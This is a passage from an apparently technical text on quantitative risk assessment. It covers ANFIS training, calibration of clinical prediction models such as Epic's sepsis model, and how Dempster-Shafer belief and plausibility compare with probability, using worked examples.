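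The broad advice about bleeding and teamwork is more robust than the order of individual errors, but the hospital could have reached it without a fault tree. When a tree has only OR gates and each event appears once, the most critical events are those with the highest ratings, so averaging the experts' ratings would give the same order without Onisawa's formula. Converting ratings to probabilities can be useful for ranking when the tree also contains AND gates or recorded failure rates. An analyst with such a tree could repeat the calculation with several defuzzification rules and act only on the causes that stay near the top. If the decision depends on the probability itself, it would be better to ask the experts directly for probabilities and ranges, because their answers would have a meaning that someone could check.

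## How neural and neuro-fuzzy systems learn a risk estimate

The fuzzy systems described so far depend on numbers that somebody chose, such as the 20 percent wall loss at which a pipe starts to count as highly corroded. A learning program adjusts such numbers until its output matches a set of examples. Its estimates can be no better than the examples, so the source and number of those examples matter.

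### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant and passes the total through a curve. A single unit could estimate the yearly probability that a pipe leaks:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}$$

Here $x_1$ is the fraction of its wall the pipe has lost, and $x_2$ is the number of decades since its last inspection. With $b = -6$, $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 1.25$, a pipe that has lost half its wall and gone 8 years without inspection gets a total of −6 + 2 + 1 = −3, which the curve converts to 0.047. Larger networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next, which lets them represent more complicated patterns, such as corrosion that matters only at high pressure.

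Training usually starts from random weights. The program compares its output for each example with the target, the answer recorded for that example, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation efficiently calculates those directions by working backwards from the output.

A network with enough weights can fit accidental features of its training examples, which makes it worse on new cases. Developers detect this overfitting by testing the network on examples kept out of training. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the manual for a widely used tool, describes keeping the settings that give the lowest error on these validation examples.

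### The five layers of ANFIS

Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, point out that backpropagation works for any smooth function with adjustable parameters, including a set of fuzzy rules as well as a neural network. Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, used this to build the best-known neuro-fuzzy system, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system. This system can start from an expert's rules and adjust them to fit data.

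ANFIS arranges a Takagi-Sugeno system, in which each rule ends in a number or a formula, as a network with five layers. The pipe from the earlier example passes through them like this:

| Layer | Calculation | Result for the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Membership degrees | Corrosion: high 0.75, low 0.25; gap: long 0.6, short 0.4 |
| 2 | Strength of each rule (product) | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 |
| 3 | Each strength divided by their total | Unchanged, because the total is 1 |
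| 4 | Each share multiplied by the rule's conclusion | 0.036, 0.009, 0.003, 0.0005 |
| 5 | Sum | 0.0485 |

Only the first and fourth layers have adjustable parameters. Those in the first layer set the shapes of the membership functions, and those in the fourth set the rules' conclusions. An ANFIS usually has far fewer parameters than a neural network. Zanineli and colleagues trained both to predict where an electron is likely to be. Their ANFIS versions had 39 or 45 parameters and their neural network had 2,305, though the neural network was more accurate.

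### One training step

Suppose the target for this pipe is 0.02, so the output of 0.0485 is 0.0285 too high. The simplest training method changes each rule's conclusion in proportion to the error and to the rule's share of the total strength:

$$y_k^{\text{new}} = y_k - \eta\,(\hat{y} - t)\,w_k$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the output, $t$ the target, $w_k$ the rule's share and $\eta$ the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the conclusion of the first rule, for highly corroded pipes with long inspection gaps, changes from 0.08 to 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.0285 × 0.45, or about 0.074. The other three fall to about 0.026, 0.018 and 0.004. The new output is 0.044, which is closer to the target, and further steps would bring it closer still.

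ANFIS usually speeds up training by alternating between two steps. It first holds the membership functions fixed, which makes the output a weighted sum of the conclusions, so the program can solve directly for the conclusions that give the smallest squared error over all the examples. It then adjusts the membership functions in small steps and repeats the cycle.

The arithmetic is the same wherever the 0.02 came from. It could be an engineer's opinion of this pipe, or it could mean that 2 of 100 similar pipes leaked within a year. If it is an opinion, the system learns to imitate the engineer. If the engineer's ratings are all five times too high, a perfectly trained system's estimates will be too, and a test against more of the same engineer's ratings will show almost no error. A low error on that test therefore shows only that the system reproduces the engineer's ratings, which may be wrong.

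### Where published systems got their answers

Many neuro-fuzzy risk systems learn from opinions or formulas, and some of their developers describe the results as if the systems had learned from events. In *Development of a Fuzzy Risk Assessment Model for Information Security Management*, Zdorenko, Yanko and colleagues (2025) trained an ANFIS with eight rules to rate threats to an organisation's data from the probability of a threat, the cost of the losses and the level of vulnerability. They write that training avoids the subjectivity of expert assessments, and they report 95 percent accuracy in sorting cases into risk categories, compared with 90 percent for a fuzzy system with fixed expert settings and 85 percent for the classical formula, which multiplies probability by cost.

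The examples were artificial, and the paper gives their number only as "N". Each had a "true" risk level that was meant to come from a detailed analysis of the scenario. In all seven examples printed in the paper, the true risk is exactly the probability times the cost. For example, a threat with a probability of 0.00001 and a cost of 1,000 has a risk of 0.01. The classical formula would therefore have made no errors on these seven given the same inputs. Zdorenko and colleagues gave it experts' estimates instead, which may explain its lower score.

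The reported error is also puzzling. The ANFIS had a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, which is ten times the largest risk among the printed examples. A program that always output zero would have a mean squared error of about 0.00003 on those seven examples. The unpublished examples may have had much larger risks, or the developers may have rescaled the data. Either way, the test involved no real security incidents.

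Al-Momen and Ghasemlounia (2023), in *Developing a Fuzzy Inference Model for Construction Project Risk Management in Iraq*, collected ratings from 70 experts on 41 risk factors, such as unclear specifications and late payments. The experts rated each factor's probability and its effects on cost, time and quality. The researchers averaged the ratings, multiplied each factor's probability by its impact and trained an ANFIS with 25 rules to reproduce the products. The published cost targets for the first 21 factors match these products. The remaining rows of the input table appear to be misprinted, since each repeats most of the row above.

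This system therefore learned to multiply two numbers. Its average error on cost was 0.0013, but it was tested on the same 41 factors used to train it. A close fit to 41 examples is not surprising when training can adjust 25 conclusions and ten membership functions.

The trained rules have a more serious problem. They assign a risk of 0.198 to a factor with medium probability and a low impact on cost, but a risk of 0 to one with medium probability and a very high impact on cost. At the same probability, the rules for a very high impact on time and on quality give about 0.32. Most likely, none of the 41 factors triggered the second cost rule, so training never moved its conclusion from a starting value of zero. A new factor that fitted both "medium" probability and "very high" cost impact well would get a risk close to zero, and the average error would not reflect this.

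In *Fuzzyneuron Model of the Ship Propulsion Risk*, Brandowski, Mielewczyk and colleagues (2011) trained a neural network on the opinions of 50 ship engineers to estimate how often a ship would lose propulsion. A separate panel judged how often this would lead to a serious casualty, although most of its members had never experienced one. The model's risk estimates went up to about 5 percent, depending on the ship's condition and the length of the forecast. Brandowski and colleagues compared this with the actual rate of serious casualties, about 2 percent of ships each year, and the order of magnitude seemed right. But a model that gave every ship a 2 percent risk would have passed the same check. They also acknowledged that networks need a lot of data and that it may be too late by the time a ship has produced enough.

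### How many cases a rare event needs

Training on outcomes avoids copying the experts' mistakes, but each outcome carries little information. The target is 1 if a pipe leaks within the year and 0 if it does not. In the training step above, a leak would raise the first rule's conclusion from 0.08 to 0.29, and a year without one would lower it to 0.069. Over thousands of pipes, with much smaller steps, the conclusion settles near the true frequency of leaks. If only a few pipes leak, the result depends heavily on which ones happened to.

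A simple calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. If each case has a probability $p$ of ending in the event, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An operator with 300 leak-free pipe-years can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability of a leak is below 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 cases if no event occurs and about 47,000 if one does.

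The cases must also resemble the one being assessed. If a system sorts pipes into ten risk groups, the operator needs 30,000 clean cases in a group to support that claim about the group. Learning what separates dangerous cases from safe ones is even harder. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 30,000 cases would contain about three events, far too few to set even the 39 parameters of a small ANFIS. A developer can train on a more common event, such as minor leaks, but must then assume that minor leaks and ruptures have the same causes.

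### Measuring and repairing calibration

When events are common enough, analysts can check a system's estimated probabilities with a reliability diagram. They group cases with similar estimates and plot each group's average estimate against the share of its cases in which the event happened. If the system is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

Suppose a system rates 1,000 patients for the risk of a serious complication:

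| Stated risk | Patients | Complications | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 40% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The system correctly identifies the group at higher risk, but its probabilities are twice as high as they should be, so both points lie below the diagonal. The Brier score, where lower is better, combines both aspects of performance:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1 - o_k)$$

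Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$, $N$ the total number of cases, $f_k$ the stated probability and $o_k$ the observed frequency. The first sum measures miscalibration and is 0.010 in this example. The second is 0.070 and gets smaller as the groups separate patients better. Together they give a score of 0.080, which is worse than the 0.074 from giving every patient the average risk of 8 percent. Someone who needed probabilities would therefore do better to use the average than this system, even though the system ranks patients better than chance.

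The repair is easy if outcomes are available. Replacing 10 percent with 5 and 40 with 20 brings the score down to 0.070 without changing the ranking. With more varied ratings, analysts usually fit a curve, such as:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Changing $a$ moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing $b$ spreads them out or draws them together. The analyst then needs further cases to check the correction.

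Medical models often need this kind of repair when they are used on new patients. In *Prediction modelling of inpatient neonatal mortality in high-mortality settings*, the discrimination of a score for newborn babies fell only slightly on new data, from 0.92 to 0.89. But its calibration intercept, which corresponds to $a$ in the formula, was −0.72, so the odds of death were about half those predicted. A baby with a predicted risk of 20 percent had an actual risk of about 11 percent. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes the opposite error. A model developed for family doctors had a discrimination of 0.84 on one set of hospital patients, but 1.5 times as many of them had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as the model predicted.

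Calibration can also remain good while ranking gets worse. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* describes a model that predicts whether a blood test will find bacteria. Its discrimination, which measures ranking, fell from 0.81 at its home hospital in the Netherlands to 0.75 at one in the United States, but its probabilities still appeared well calibrated. A hospital therefore needs to check both properties, but published studies concentrate on ranking. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, extracted a discrimination figure from 64 of them. Only 27 studies tested their models on outside data, and three had prospective evidence.

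### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a model can go wrong even with plenty of cases. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression, the same form as the single-unit pipe formula. Researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than the three neuro-fuzzy systems above.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model across nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported discrimination between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, but only 12 percent of them developed sepsis. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

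Much of the gap came from the training targets. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The targets therefore partly reflected doctors' opinions, although they looked like outcomes. As a result, the model learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet noticed it.

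A later study of 77,000 patients measured this effect directly. The model's discrimination was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined discrimination of 0.65 across three studies of the model.

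Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, an improvement where the first version had failed. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

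False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the model's misses don't include cases that doctors never treated.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on what counts as a prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most studies use each patient's highest score, and with that method Tuttle and colleagues found a discrimination of 0.86 in 31,951 hospital stays. But they took the highest score from the 8 hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else, so they measured the two groups differently. When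 they assessed predictions hour by hour, discrimination fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours, a common way to reduce the number of alerts staff receive, lowered discrimination to 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

Wong and colleagues got higher figures for individual predictions, between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours. The studies used different calculations, and Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local tuning, so neither result refutes the other. The hour-by-hour figures are more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a probability. At their threshold of 25, 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, but a reader could easily take a score of 25 to mean a 25 percent risk.

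### Shift between training and use

Shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it assesses. For example, the patients may be sicker, or doctors may order tests at a different stage. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

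The second version's scores were not comparable between hospitals, even after local tuning. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

Some models perform well despite shift. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 emergency visits in a different health system and found a discrimination of 0.906 to 0.960. Shift is still a reason to test a model locally before relying on it.

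Using a system can also cause shift. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the recorded definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions. By contrast, if operators repair every pipe with a high risk rating, those pipes stop leaking, and a system retrained on the new records could learn that badly corroded pipes are safe.

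### What training does to the words

People often choose ANFIS over an ordinary neural network because they can read its rules. But training also adjusts the membership functions, so it can reduce the error by changing what the words in the rules mean. In the pipe example, the output is 0.014 + 0.046$h$, where $h$ is the degree to which the pipe is highly corroded. Training could reach the target of 0.02 by reducing $h$ from 0.75 to 0.13, without changing any rule's conclusion. "Highly corroded" might then begin at 45 percent wall loss and apply fully only at 83 percent. The rule would still read as the engineer wrote it, but a pipe that had lost half its wall would count as highly corroded only to degree 0.13.

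Something similar happened in the Iraqi construction system, but because of the range of the data. On the experts' questionnaire, "medium" probability was centred on 0.5, "high" on 0.75 and "very high" on 1. Averaging the answers narrowed the values to between about 0.21 and 0.58, and the trained system spread all five labels over that range. A probability near 0.58 therefore counted as "very high", though on the original scale it was closer to "medium".

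Training can also make two words overlap until they mean almost the same thing. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, explain that narrow, well-separated membership functions can make training unstable, because the size of each adjustment grows steeply as a bell-shaped function gets narrower. Many developers therefore start with wide functions, which overlap more. Khaled and colleagues measure the separation between neighbouring words by their centres $c$ and widths $\sigma$:

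$$D = \sqrt{(c_1 - c_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}$$

The method alternates between steps that reduce the prediction error and steps that move the centres to bring $D$ closer to a chosen target. It also uses a type of curve that keeps training stable when the functions are narrow. In about 5,000 experiments on nine datasets, it consistently reached the target separation with competitive accuracy.

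This helps to keep the words distinct, but training can still change their meaning. Two functions with the same centre can get a high $D$ if one is much wider than the other. Training could also move the start of "highly corroded" from 20 percent wall loss to 45 while keeping it clearly separate from "low corrosion". An engineer would have to compare the trained membership functions with the original definitions to catch this, and either limit how far training can move the functions or rename the words.

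## How ignorance can be shown beside or instead of a single probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on, so some analysts also report how strong the evidence is for and against the harm, and how much is unknown. Others think probability can show this if the analyst gives a distribution or a range instead of one value.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief on how experts discuss the danger of an AI catastrophe, uses a die to introduce two alternatives to probability, belief and plausibility. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two known blanks could have one. A reasonable probability is 1/3, because a third of the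 sides seen so far have a star.

These terms come from evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed. The analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes, not just single outcomes. Belief in a claim $A$ is the total weight of the sets that guarantee it, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the belief in its opposite:

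$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = 1 - \text{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

Here $m(B)$ is the weight on the set $B$. For the die, "star" has a weight of 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and "star or blank" has the remaining 3/6, which supports neither outcome on its own.

Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), which is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] for the die. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

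$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Two experts with the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both report a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. The first has a lot of evidence against catastrophe and gives it a plausibility of only 0.25, while the second knows almost nothing and gives it a plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker would want to know which expert the estimate came from.

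The formula makes a strong assumption, because it lets even very slight evidence determine the odds. If the analyst instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the first expert's probability would stay at 0.25, but the second's would move to 0.499 and the die's from 1/3 to 5/12. For an expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives an absurd probability of 1. Lohn suggests that some experts who give a probability of 25 percent may mean this triplet.

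Lohn's main recommendation, which does not depend on the formula, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. The answers could show where experts actually disagree. Lohn shows that two groups whose estimates of extinction risk differed 250-fold could have had the same belief in extinction and differed only in the evidence they saw against it.

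### Two witnesses

Evidence theory becomes more controversial when analysts combine sources. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her word alone gives a belief of 0.8 in his guilt but a belief of 0 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, there are four cases:

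| Mrs. Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Anyone could have done it |

Dempster's rule removes the impossible case and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

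$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sources' weights and $K$ is the conflict, here 0.6. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.5 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. The belief in Mustard's guilt is therefore 0.5 and its plausibility is 0.625. Yager's rule, a common alternative, adds the conflict to the ignorance instead. It gives a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.85.

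Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, points out that Dempster's rule requires that, after both witnesses have spoken, learning that one is right would not change our confidence in the other. It is not enough that the witnesses have not influenced each other. The requirement is not met here, because if Mrs. Peacock is right, Miss Scarlett must be wrong.

Suppose there are six equally likely suspects, and an unreliable witness names one of them at random. An ordinary probability calculation then gives a 0.52 probability that Mustard did it, which is inside the range from Dempster's rule. But if Miss Scarlett has a grudge and always names Plum when she is unreliable, the probability rises to 0.76, well above the plausibility of 0.625. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability when sources conflict.

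When experts state how certain they are of an event, the analyst also has to decide whether the remaining percentage represents ignorance or certainty that the event won't occur. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they are instead 85 and 80 percent certain that no catastrophe will occur, Dempster's rule gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) = 0.042, less than one-seventh as much.

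Neither rule suits experts who have read the same articles, because both rules would count the shared evidence twice. For such experts, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each of the experts' weights to a power and then multiplies the results. In one of Lohn's examples, this gives a belief of 0.052, compared with 0.078 from Dempster's rule.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for evidence theory, restates it. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains, so the tumour gets a belief of 0.0001 / 0.0001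 = 1, or certainty, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the analyst treats the diagnoses as independent evidence and starts with equal probabilities for the three diseases. The problem comes largely from the zero probabilities. The first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, and no other evidence can raise the combined probability of either disease above zero.

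Allowing for a small amount of doubt about the doctors corrects most of the error. If the analyst considers each doctor 99 percent reliable and assigns the remaining 1 percent to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives beliefs of about 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and 0.015 for a tumour. Yager's rule, applied without this doubt, gives a tumour a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1, which means the doctors' combined opinion provides almost no information about whether the patient has one.

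A third repair, the disjunctive rule, assumes only that at least one doctor is right. It puts a weight of 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.02. *Zadeh Example* gets the same result from Dempster's rule by modelling the problem as a small network. Dezert, Tchamova and Han tested the example with an electronic circuit and concluded that the result invalidates Dempster's rule. But the circuit shows only how its own signals combine, and doctors' opinions need not combine in the same way.

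Walley gives a more damaging example, in which no sources disagree. It can be pictured as a sensor that reports a whole number from 1 to 10,000. In 99 percent of cases it works normally and every number is equally likely. In the other 1 percent, a fault produces the number by an unknown process. Dempster's rule reduces the probability that the sensor is working normally from 0.99 before the reading to 0.0098 after it, whatever the number is.

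This happens because the rule compares the 0.000099 chance that the sensor is normal and reports that number with the whole 0.01 chance of a fault, as if a fault were certain to produce that number. Someone who knew that an operator would use the rule could be certain of making money from the operator by betting against normal operation before the reading and on it afterwards. Walley's own method gives a range from 0.0098 to 1, which is consistent with the initial information but is little help in deciding whether to trust the sensor.

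### Distributions and ranges of probabilities

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that such schemes are unnecessary because probability is all an AI system needs. Cheeseman held that a distribution over the unknown probability can show how much evidence there is. His example is a box that produces a string of digits. A sensible observer gives the next digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7, both before seeing any digits and after seeing 10,000, with 1,000 of each kind in no noticeable order. But Cheeseman puts the distribution's standard deviation at about 0.003 after the 10,000 digits, much smaller than at the start.

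The same approach works for Lohn's die. The probability of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many of the three unseen sides have a star. Belief and plausibility are the ends of that range, 1/6 and 4/6. A probabilist also assigns a probability to each value, for example 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 if every unseen side is equally likely to be blank or starred. The distribution contains more information than the range, but only because the analyst assumed something about the unseen sides.

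Cheeseman adds that a single number is enough for making a decision if no more evidence is available, because the average of the distribution leads to the same choice as the whole distribution. This is true of one valve, but not always of a fault tree. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same new type, and cooling fails only if both do. Engineers are 90 percent sure that the design is good, with a failure probability of 0.001, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is bad, with a failure probability of 0.091. The average is 0.01, and the AND gate would turn this into 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But both valves have the same design, so the correct calculation is:

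$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

Using the single number understates the risk by a factor of about eight. For larger trees, a simulation like SaferAI's can draw one failure probability for each type of component in each run. A Bayesian network can have a similar effect by including "good design" and "bad design" as possible shared causes for both valves.

Analysts who are unwilling to assign a probability to the bad design can use imprecise probabilities, which give only a lower and an upper bound. Each valve's failure probability is then between 0.001 and 0.091, and if both valves have the same design, the chance of losing cooling is between 0.000001 and 0.0083. Repeating the calculation on a computer, however many times, would not narrow this wide range.

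Walley interprets the bounds as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. In *An interactive method of fuzzy probability elicitation in risk analysis*, Vicente, Jiménez and Mateos likewise ask experts to choose between a lottery and a bet on the event, changing the probability of winning the lottery until the expert no longer prefers the lottery. Experts are often indifferent over a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4, instead of at one point.

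The analyst then repeats the exercise with a different kind of bet. If this gives 0.25 to 0.35, the two ranges form a trapezoidal fuzzy number with corners at 0.2, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4. If the ranges do not overlap, the expert has been inconsistent. The published formula for the second kind of bet needs correcting because it gives the probability that the event will not happen. Vicente and colleagues illustrate the method with invented answers, so they do not show whether real experts' ranges contain the truth.

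Kutej and Rass leave imprecise probabilities out of their five families of methods because they concentrate on what risk managers commonly use.

### Whether probability is enough

People who favor using only probability rely largely on two arguments that any other system is irrational. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based one on betting. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.3 that a pipe will burst and 0.5 that it will not, and will buy or sell tickets on each outcome for $0.30 and $0.50. A ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. An opponent can buy one of each for $0.80 and collect $1 whether or not the pipe bursts. Only numbers that obey the rules of probability protect the engineer from a guaranteed loss. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* adds that this view removes the traditional distinction between risks that people can quantify and uncertainty that they cannot.

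Walley replies that the argument assumes a single price for both buying and selling, which he calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision". If $0.30 and $0.50 are only the most the engineer would pay for each ticket, the opponent has no certain profit. The engineer is then in effect giving a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the probability of a burst. Walley asks what precise probability anyone could give for drawing a red ball from an urn when they know only that the balls are coloured.

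The physicist Richard Cox argued from logic instead. He assumed that the credibility of two claims together depends on the credibility of the first and the credibility of the second given the first, and that the credibility of a claim determines that of its opposite. From these assumptions and some technical conditions, he concluded that credibility must follow the rules of probability, a result Cheeseman relies on.

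Didier Dubois and Henri Prade object to the second assumption in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (late 1980s). If the credibility of a claim determines the credibility of its opposite, one number describes both, so Cox has excluded belief and plausibility from the start. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, examined several sets of assumptions that would support such a theorem and found them all rather strong and arguably unnatural. Colyvan (2008), in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, also rejects the assumptions. Cox's argument is therefore strong for someone who has already decided to use a single number, but it gives little reason to decide that.

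Probability has a better defence in practice. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) issued the challenge that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better. Cheeseman gives an example from MYCIN, the early medical expert system. An expert agreed that certain observations supported a streptococcus infection to degree 0.7, but denied that they supported its absence to degree 0.3. MYCIN's developers concluded that they should measure evidence for and against separately.

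Cheeseman replies that the argument leaves out the starting probability. If only 1 percent of infections are due to streptococcus, the observations raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower the probability of its absence from 0.99 to 0.3. The 0.3 is what is left of the initial 0.99, so it is not evidence against streptococcus.

Probability works when someone can list the possibilities and give them starting probabilities. In an example from Dubois and Prade, someone who knows nothing about a horse race might give a probability of 0.5 to both "horse 4 will win" and "an even-numbered horse will win", which implies that no other even-numbered horse can win. A probabilist would first find out how many horses are running. Dubois and Prade reply that the developers of an expert system often cannot list every possibility, and that giving an equal share to "all other possibilities" is not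 convincing. Evidence theory allows a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for both statements without contradiction.

Fioretti (2023) argues in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice* that an extended form of evidence theory can express the fear of events that nobody can yet imagine. Someone still has to choose the number that expresses this fear, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

In the murder example, the probability calculation could take account of Miss Scarlett's grudge, which Dempster's rule could not, but it needed the number of suspects and a description of how unreliable witnesses behave. Probability makes better use of this information if the analyst has it, but without it a range is a more honest summary than a precise figure based on invented assumptions. Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, accepts that belief functions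 also need a carefully designed argument and cannot simply be attached to a list of rules.

### Vague words and uncertain events

Fuzzy logic addresses a different problem, vagueness. Whether a pipe is "badly corroded" may not have a clear yes-or-no answer even after an engineer has measured the corrosion exactly, while whether it will burst this year has a definite answer that nobody knows yet. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh argued that probability cannot express vague events and vague probabilities.

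Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, replied that probability can represent the same things. Both sides may be right, because a membership degree can come from a probability distribution over the meanings of a word. Suppose 100 engineers each have their own cut-off for "highly corroded", spread evenly between 20 and 60 percent wall loss. For a pipe that has lost half its wall, 75 of them would use the term, which gives the same degree of 0.75 as the membership function described earlier. Dubois and Prade use this construction to connect fuzzy sets with evidence theory:

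$$\mu(x) = \sum_{A \ni x} m(A)$$

Each $A$ is a possible meaning of the word, such as "more than 35 percent", and $m(A)$ is the share of people who use that meaning. The sum covers every meaning that includes the measurement $x$.

The degree does not show how likely the pipe is to have lost half its wall. Suppose an inspector reports only that a pipe is "highly corroded". The word fits a 50 percent loss to degree 0.75 and a 30 percent loss to degree 0.25. But if records show that 90 percent of pipes have lost 30 percent of their walls and the other 10 percent have lost half, the milder corrosion is more likely:

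$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.75$$

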